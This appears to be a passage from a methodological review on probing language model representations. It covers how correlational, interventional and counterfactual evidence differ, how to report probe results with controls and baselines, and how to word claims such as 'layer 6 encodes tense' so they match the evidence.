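| Association | Do the vectors at this layer predict refusal? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | The model represents refusal here, or this layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the vectors change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect will extend to new kinds of attack |
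| Counterfactual | The model complied with this harmful request. Which change would have made it refuse? | This change would have caused refusal in this case | The same change would work on other requests |

A probe tests whether p(refusal | *h*) differs from p(refusal), where *h* is the vector. An intervention tests whether p(refusal | do(*h* := *h*′)) differs from p(refusal), where "do" means that the researcher sets the vector to *h*′ whatever the request was. The two tests can give very different results. An earlier layer might detect that a request is about weapons, and this might both lead to refusal and leave a trace in *h*. A probe on *h* would then predict refusal accurately, even if changing the trace had no effect on refusal. Joshi and colleagues point out that this happens in practice. A probe can be very accurate even when pushing the vectors in the probe's direction doesn't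 reliably change behavior.

All comparisons of probing accuracy, including those with control datasets, are on the lowest rung. The link that Lovering and colleagues found is also on that rung, because they varied the training examples but not how easy the features were to extract. Amnesic probing and the experiment on verb agreement are on the middle rung. Kumar and colleagues' result shows that interventions still have to be described carefully. "Removing these 45 directions lowers BERT's accuracy" follows directly from the experiment, but "removing part of speech lowers BERT's accuracy" also assumes that the directions carry little else.

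Counterfactual claims are easier to check for a language model than for a patient or an economy, because a researcher can change a vector and run the same request again. The effects of untried changes remain uncertain.

### Does "represents" imply use?

On the ladder, a successful probe doesn't support "the model represents refusal here". Some researchers would disagree, because they define representation by information alone. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) studies whether language models represent the options they don't choose. It distinguishes information about possible futures from the computation that builds it and from its effect on the choice. What Sion calls representational content requires only the information, so a model could represent a path through a maze without the path influencing its decision.

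A high score is still not enough to meet Sion's definition, because a probe might get the answer from something else in the vectors. In one experiment, a probe that identified the path the model had chosen could find the other path by elimination. When Sion redesigned the test to prevent one form of this shortcut, the probe scored 52.1%, which was not significantly better than chance.

The argument for requiring use is that, if information alone were enough, almost every model would represent everything its input reveals, and the word "represent" would hardly distinguish one model from another. Requiring use also helps make sense of how a model can represent something wrongly. The recurrent network read a singular subject and then preferred a plural verb. It is natural to say that it had represented the subject as plural, because that would explain its mistake. Even the philosophical defence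 of probes for truth includes this requirement.

One objection to requiring that the model use the information is that use depends on the task. A model may need tense to translate a sentence but not to judge its sentiment, and it would be odd to say that the same vector represents tense in one case and not in the other. People who use one model's vectors to build another system also care about what the vectors contain, whether or not the original model used it. A reasonable compromise is to require that the model use the information in at least some of its ordinary tasks. But a researcher can rarely test enough tasks to show that the model uses it in none of them. For example, BERT's last layer contains information about phrase boundaries that seems to make no difference when BERT predicts a word it can already see, but that information might matter for another task.

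## How to report and word a probing result

Researchers have proposed many rules for reporting probing experiments. Most help readers see how the experiment produced its score or which other explanations of it remain.

### What a report should contain

Belinkov gives the most general advice. He asks researchers to define the original task, dataset and model as clearly as the probing task, dataset and classifier, and to give a lower and an upper bound for the score. For a property of words, he recommends a control task, and for a property of sentences, control datasets like those of Ravichander and colleagues. What else to report depends on the question:

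| Question | What Belinkov recommends |
|---|---|
| How easy is the property to extract? | Measure the probe's complexity |
| How good is a new kind of probe? | Report the trade-off between accuracy and complexity |
| Does the model use the property? | Intervene on the representation |

A researcher who only wants to know which of two layers makes tense easier to predict can skip the intervention, and Belinkov does not argue that every study needs every control. Without the intervention, though, the researcher can't claim that the model uses tense.

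Li and colleagues found that control accuracy also depends on the representation, so a report that gives selectivity should include the control accuracy for each representation.

*Pareto Probing*, by Pimentel and colleagues, recommends plotting a probe's accuracy against its complexity instead of reporting a single point, and stating what the complexity metric measures. Limiting the rank of a linear probe's weight matrix prevents the probe from learning some functions, whereas penalizing the matrix's nuclear norm only makes those functions less likely. Two papers may therefore mean different things by a "simple" probe.

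Testing 12 layers on one task, with two probe families and 50 settings of each, requires 1,200 probes, or 2,400 with the control task. Probe-Ably, the software presented in *Does My Representation Capture X?*, automates much of this work. The user supplies the vectors, the labels and a settings file, and the program trains linear and multilayer probes of varying complexity and plots their accuracy and selectivity. The paper advises watching for the point where selectivity starts to fall as the probes get more complex, because accuracy beyond that point is less trustworthy. It also recommends comparing trends across representations rather than interpreting the scores for one fixed set of representations.

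If the user does not supply a control task, Probe-Ably assigns random labels to the examples. If each occurrence of a word gets its own random label, every probe will score near chance on the control task, so selectivity will look high even for a probe that memorizes well. Anyone probing a property of words should supply a control task with one random label per word type, as the Probe-Ably paper does in its demonstration on BERT.

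### Uncertainty and remaining explanations

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to treat a probing result as a statistical estimate. They should first declare the task, which for a probe means the kind of text, the probe family and the measure of error. They should then report

- the error that remains with the best probe, since a large one suggests that the family is a poor choice,
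- whether other explanations fit the data equally well,
- how much the result varies with the random seed, the dataset and the choices made in the analysis,
- a comparison with explicit null models, such as randomized networks, and
- the scope of the claim, including whether it is descriptive or causal.

The paper offers a formal notation for the task. Not every author needs to use it, but authors should be able to name their choices if asked.

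A control's score is also uncertain. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) uses two controls, one with random labels and one with random directions, and divides the difference between the probe's score and each control's average by that control's spread. The two controls differed more in spread than in average score. For example, if a probe scores 0.80 and both controls average 0.60, with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.10, the probe is 10 standard deviations above the first control but only 2 above the second.

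Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state three things with every claim about a model's internals: the quantity the method estimates, the changes they made to the model, and the hypotheses the evidence can't distinguish. An ordinary probe estimates how well a certain kind of classifier predicts a property, and the researcher makes no changes to the model. The hypotheses left open include both that the model uses the property and that the property is only a by-product of something else the model uses.

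Their checklist for authors covers this in seven short entries. The author writes down what the experiment measured, what level of causal evidence the method provides and what level the claim needs, and revises one or the other if they don't match. The author also lists the alternative explanations not ruled out (such as "the probe may use word length"), the conditions varied to test robustness, and the models, languages and tasks to which the result applies.

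### How a checkpoint rule produced false gains

Few of these lists mention how the researcher decided when to stop training the probe, but this choice can produce a false finding. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (Liang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with image classifiers. These networks compute routing signals, such as weights that determine which parts of the network process an image. Giving a probe these signals along with the classifier's confidence often helps it predict whether the classifier's answer is correct. Researchers commonly take this to mean that the signals contain information about errors that the confidence doesn't.

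Liang and colleagues tested the inference on data where it had to be false. They kept the real confidence scores and routing signals but replaced the "correct" and "wrong" labels with random ones, drawn with probabilities that depended only on the confidence scores, so routing could add no information. A probe with one hidden layer still showed a gain from routing in 308 of 600 tests, while a linear probe showed none.

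The cause was a mismatch between two measures. The software kept the version of each probe with the best validation *accuracy*, but the researchers compared the probes by their *loss*, which can differ greatly between versions that are equally accurate. To isolate the effect, Liang and colleagues trained each probe once for 100 rounds and applied both rules to the same training run:

| Rule for choosing the version | False detections in 120 tests | Average round chosen, confidence only | Average round chosen, confidence and routing |
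|---|---|---|---|
| Highest validation accuracy | 50 | 18 | 37 |
| Lowest validation loss | 0 | 56 | 42 |

Selecting by accuracy picked the confidence-only probe much too early, so its probabilities were poor and the other probe looked better. The same thing happened in a second implementation, with 83 false detections against none. Replacing the routing signals with random noise still produced 80 false detections against none, so the apparent gain did not require any structure in the routing.

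Choosing by loss removed the false detections but didn't make the comparison sensitive. When the researchers planted a weak signal of about 0.007 bits, the corrected comparison missed it in all 20 trials in each of two settings. A permutation test, which compares the real routing signals with signals reassigned among images with similar outputs, found it in 11 of the 20 trials in one setting and 10 of the 20 in the other.

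Liang and colleagues recommend that authors make four choices explicit:

1. **Fitting and selection.** Report the training loss, the validation measure and the rule for choosing the final version of both probes, and fix a suitable selection score in advance.
2. **The reference.** Say what the comparison assumes, and put any shuffled data through the same fitting and selection as the real data.
3. **The representations.** State exactly what the baseline and the tested features contain. A sorted list of class probabilities, for example, no longer shows which class each probability belongs to.
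4. **Error rates.** Measure how often the complete decision rule gives a false alarm and how often it misses effects of a relevant size.

They measured the problem only in image classifiers, with two implementations of one kind of probe. But their explanation doesn't depend on images, so a study that compares a language model's layers in bits is probably also at risk if it uses accuracy to decide when to stop training the probe. A linear probe fitted without early stopping avoids this problem.

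### From common wording to supported wording

A simple way to avoid claiming too much is to make the probe the subject of the sentence. "A linear probe predicts tense from layer 6" describes the experiment, whereas "layer 6 encodes tense" describes the model. Joshi and colleagues noticed that two papers whose wording they considered exemplary also used verbs that described what the method did rather than what the model did internally.

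The table gives replacements for six common wordings, with invented figures.

| Common wording | Wording that a probing result can support | Further evidence needed for the stronger word |
|---|---|---|
| "Layer 6 **encodes** tense" | "A linear probe predicts tense from layer 6 with 88% accuracy, compared with 75% from an untrained network" | Tests that separate tense from its correlates. If "encodes" implies a role in the model's computation, also an intervention |
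| "The model **captures** syntax" | "The same probe finds dependency edges more accurately from the model's contextual vectors than from its word vectors" | Similar results on several syntactic tasks, including sentences in which the neighbouring words are misleading |
| "The model **knows** where Rome is" | "A probe predicts the locations of cities from their names' vectors better than chance" | Correct answers from the model itself under varied wording, and an intervention that links those answers to what the probe reads |
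| "The model **represents** truth" | "A probe trained on affirmative statements about cities also ranks negated ones correctly" | Tests on other topics and other kinds of falsehood, and an intervention that changes the model's output as expected |
| "The model **does not encode** tense" | "With 10,000 training sentences, none of our linear or multilayer probes did better than the baseline" | A reason why the vectors can't contain the information, for instance that the model has not yet read the relevant words |
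| "The model **uses** tense" | "A probe can predict tense from the model's vectors" | An intervention that changes the information about tense and thereby the output, with checks that it changes little else |

"Knows" invites the most misunderstanding, because readers expect a model that knows something to be able to say it. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) has the word in its title, but its probes test whether geographical facts, such as shared borders, can be predicted from a model's representations. For numerical properties, the paper reports

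error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task / error on the control task),

where the control task shuffles the correct answers, and the paper averages its error over ten repetitions. If a probe misjudges locations by 600 km on average and the control probe by 2,000 km (invented figures), the error reduction is 0.7. This is easier to interpret than a bare distance. But shuffled answers measure only chance, so a positive value supports the wording in the middle column and nothing stronger.

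Removing one direction from the vectors may not be enough to support the claim that a model "uses" a property. *Refit the Probe* (2026) states in its subtitle that removing a single direction "Is Not a Necessity Test". The property may still be available in other directions, so a researcher should train a new probe after the removal and report its score together with the change in the model's output.

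### Model sentences

The examples below can serve as patterns. A comparison of two layers should keep the probe and the data the same and mention any known advantage of one layer:

> With the same linear probe and training data, part-of-speech accuracy was 97.2% on ELMo's first contextual layer and 96.6% on its second. The probe also learned random labels more easily from the first layer (71.2% accuracy against 65.2%), so part of the difference may be because the probe can identify words more easily from that layer.

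When two models differ in more than one respect, the report should not attribute the result to one of them (invented figures):

> A linear probe predicted tense with 91% accuracy from model A and 88% from model B, averaged over five random seeds. Model A also scored higher with a multilayer probe and with a tenth of the probe's training data. The models differ in both architecture and training text, so we do not know which caused the difference.

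For a score above a baseline, the conclusion should go only as far as the baseline allows:

> Using ELMo's first contextual layer, a bilinear probe identified the word that each word depends on in 89.7% of cases, compared with 79.9% using an untrained network over the same word vectors. Training probably made these dependencies easier for this probe to find.

The word "probably" allows for differences between ELMo's architecture and the untrained network's. If the architectures were identical and the result held over several random initializations, the writer could drop "probably".

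A null result is the hardest to report well, because it depends on what the probe could have found. One solution is to plant a signal, as Liang and colleagues did, and report how often the procedure detects it (invented figures):

> Linear probes trained on 10,000 sentences predicted with 50.8% accuracy whether the writer was angry, where guessing gives 50%. When we added a weak linear signal for anger to the vectors, the same procedure detected it in 19 of 20 trials. This layer therefore probably contains no linear signal for anger of that strength.

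Trying another probe family also helps show whether a poor result is due to the choice of probe. In some of the networks that *Refit the Probe* tested, a linear probe did poorly, and a probe with one hidden layer generally did worse (0.525 against 0.560 in one case). The linear probe therefore did not fail simply because it was linear, although a different nonlinear probe might have succeeded.

### Rewriting "ELMo encodes part of speech (97.3%)"

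Many papers would summarize a result like Hewitt and Liang's with this sentence, though Hewitt and Liang do not write it themselves. The sentence needs four changes to be defensible.

1. **"ELMo" becomes "ELMo's first contextual layer".** ELMo has several layers and the probe received vectors from only one of them.
2. **"Encodes" becomes "a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units labeled".** This says what happened and names the probe. Readers can then see that it was large enough to memorize a great deal.
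3. **"97.3%" becomes "97.3% of words in the Penn Treebank development set".** A percentage needs a text and a unit. "Held-out text" would be acceptable but slightly generous, because Hewitt and Liang also used the development set to decide when to stop training.
4. **The sentence gains a baseline.** The same kind of probe scored 97.1% on an untrained recurrent network over ELMo's word vectors.

The result is:

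> A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units correctly labeled the part of speech of 97.3% of words in the Penn Treebank development set when trained on the output of ELMo's first contextual layer, and 97.1% when trained on the output of an untrained network over the same word vectors.

The fourth change matters most. The original sentence suggests that ELMo has learned a lot about parts of speech, but the lead over the untrained network is only 0.2 points. Hewitt and Liang's tables give no margins of error, so even that may be noise. This doesn't mean that ELMo learned nothing, because this probe is a poor instrument for finding out. The linear probe separates the two networks better, so a results paragraph should start with it:

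> We trained probes to predict 45 part-of-speech tags from ELMo's first contextual layer, using 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank, and measured accuracy on the development set. A linear probe labeled 97.2% of words correctly from ELMo and 96.3% from an untrained recurrent network over the same word vectors. When we gave each word type a random tag, the linear probe scored 71.2% on ELMo and 75.7% on the untrained network, so easier memorization is unlikely to explain ELMo's higher accuracy on the real tags. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on ELMo and 97.1% on the untrained network, but it also learned 92.8% of the random tags from ELMo, so we do not base any conclusion on its accuracy. These results suggest that training made parts of speech slightly easier for a linear probe to predict. We did not test whether ELMo uses this information.

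The paragraph reports both probes because leaving out the multilayer one would hide that the difference nearly disappears with a stronger probe. It gives control accuracies as well as selectivity so that readers can compare memorization on the two networks. It uses "suggest" and "slightly" because the lead is 0.9 points with no margin of error. An author who had trained the probes from several random starts could replace both words with a figure. Without the last sentence, many readers would assume that ELMo uses the information.

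### Objections to careful wording

Some researchers would say that "encodes" is accepted shorthand for "a probe can predict" and that nobody in the field misunderstands it. Careful authors use the word freely. Pimentel and colleagues, in a paper on the difficulties of probing, conclude that contextual representations "encode much more knowledge about syntax" than non-contextual ones. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that authors often mean by it only that a property is decodable.

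The shorthand "encodes" has no single agreed meaning, even within one paper. Joshi and colleagues list it among the words for counterfactual claims when they grade other papers, but their checklist gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association. Barez and colleagues say a representation "genuinely encodes" a property when the probe's selectivity is high. Readers can't tell which meaning an author intends. The simplest remedy is to define the word once, for example: "We say that a layer encodes a property if a linear probe predicts it more accurately from that layer than from an untrained network." The shorthand is then harmless in the body of the paper, but the longer wording is safer in the title and abstract, which readers see before the definition.

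A sentence that lists every setting of the probe buries the finding. Most of those details, usually including the learning rate, belong in the methods section. A qualification belongs in the main sentence if leaving it out would change what a reasonable reader concludes, as leaving out the untrained network's score would. The essential qualifications take little space: "Part of speech is linearly decodable from ELMo's first contextual layer (97.2%; untrained network 96.3%)."

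Controls also take time and computing power. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues, however, that several null models need at most one extra run of the network over the data. Researchers can also estimate uncertainty by resampling vectors they have already stored. But with a very large model, running even the twenty randomized networks needed for a test at the 5% level may take a lot of computing power. The paper also exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses rather than test them. This is reasonable as long as researchers label the result exploratory.

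Thinking of the right control is often harder than running it. Mehrafarin and Konstas had to work out that a vector's position in a chain of reasoning was the likely shortcut before they could design controls for it. No software could have chosen those controls, and a standard control for word types would not have detected the shortcut.

### Do recent papers follow the advice?

Nobody seems to have counted how many probing papers run controls. The closest evidence is a pilot study by Joshi and colleagues, who compared the wording of claims with the methods behind them in 50 papers on the internals of models, published from 2021 to 2026. A language model, with some human checking, placed each claim and each method on a rung of the causal ladder. Of 185 claims, 53.5% were worded on a higher rung than their method, and 12.4% were two rungs too high. Claims were worded too high about as often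 in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so limited space in abstracts does not explain the mismatch.

Only 36 of the claims came from observational methods, the group that includes probing. Only a claim based on an observational method can be two rungs too high, so all 23 such claims must come from this group, or about 64% of it. But the grading rules counted "encodes" and "represents" as counterfactual wording. Under the meaning in Joshi and colleagues' own checklist, some of these claims would have matched their evidence. The grading was also uncertain, since the share of claims judged too strongly worded ranged from 34.4% to 65.6% when seven language models repeated it with identical instructions. The study is good evidence that strong verbs are common, but much weaker evidence that the researchers who used them meant the strong reading. Joshi and colleagues warn against using it to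 dismiss the findings behind the claims.

Some papers from 2026 follow the advice on controls closely. Mehrafarin and Konstas report selectivity for each of their 50 probes, and trained every control probe with the same data splits and weight penalty as the real one. All 50 probes did better than the control that shuffles outcomes within a position. *Refit the Probe* runs its shuffled-label control with ten shuffles across three model seeds, for every task, architecture and layer. On one task, tracking whether a count is odd or even, the control probes averaged between 49.8% and 50.2%, where chance is 50%, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%.

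These papers are examples rather than a representative sample, and good controls do not guarantee careful wording.
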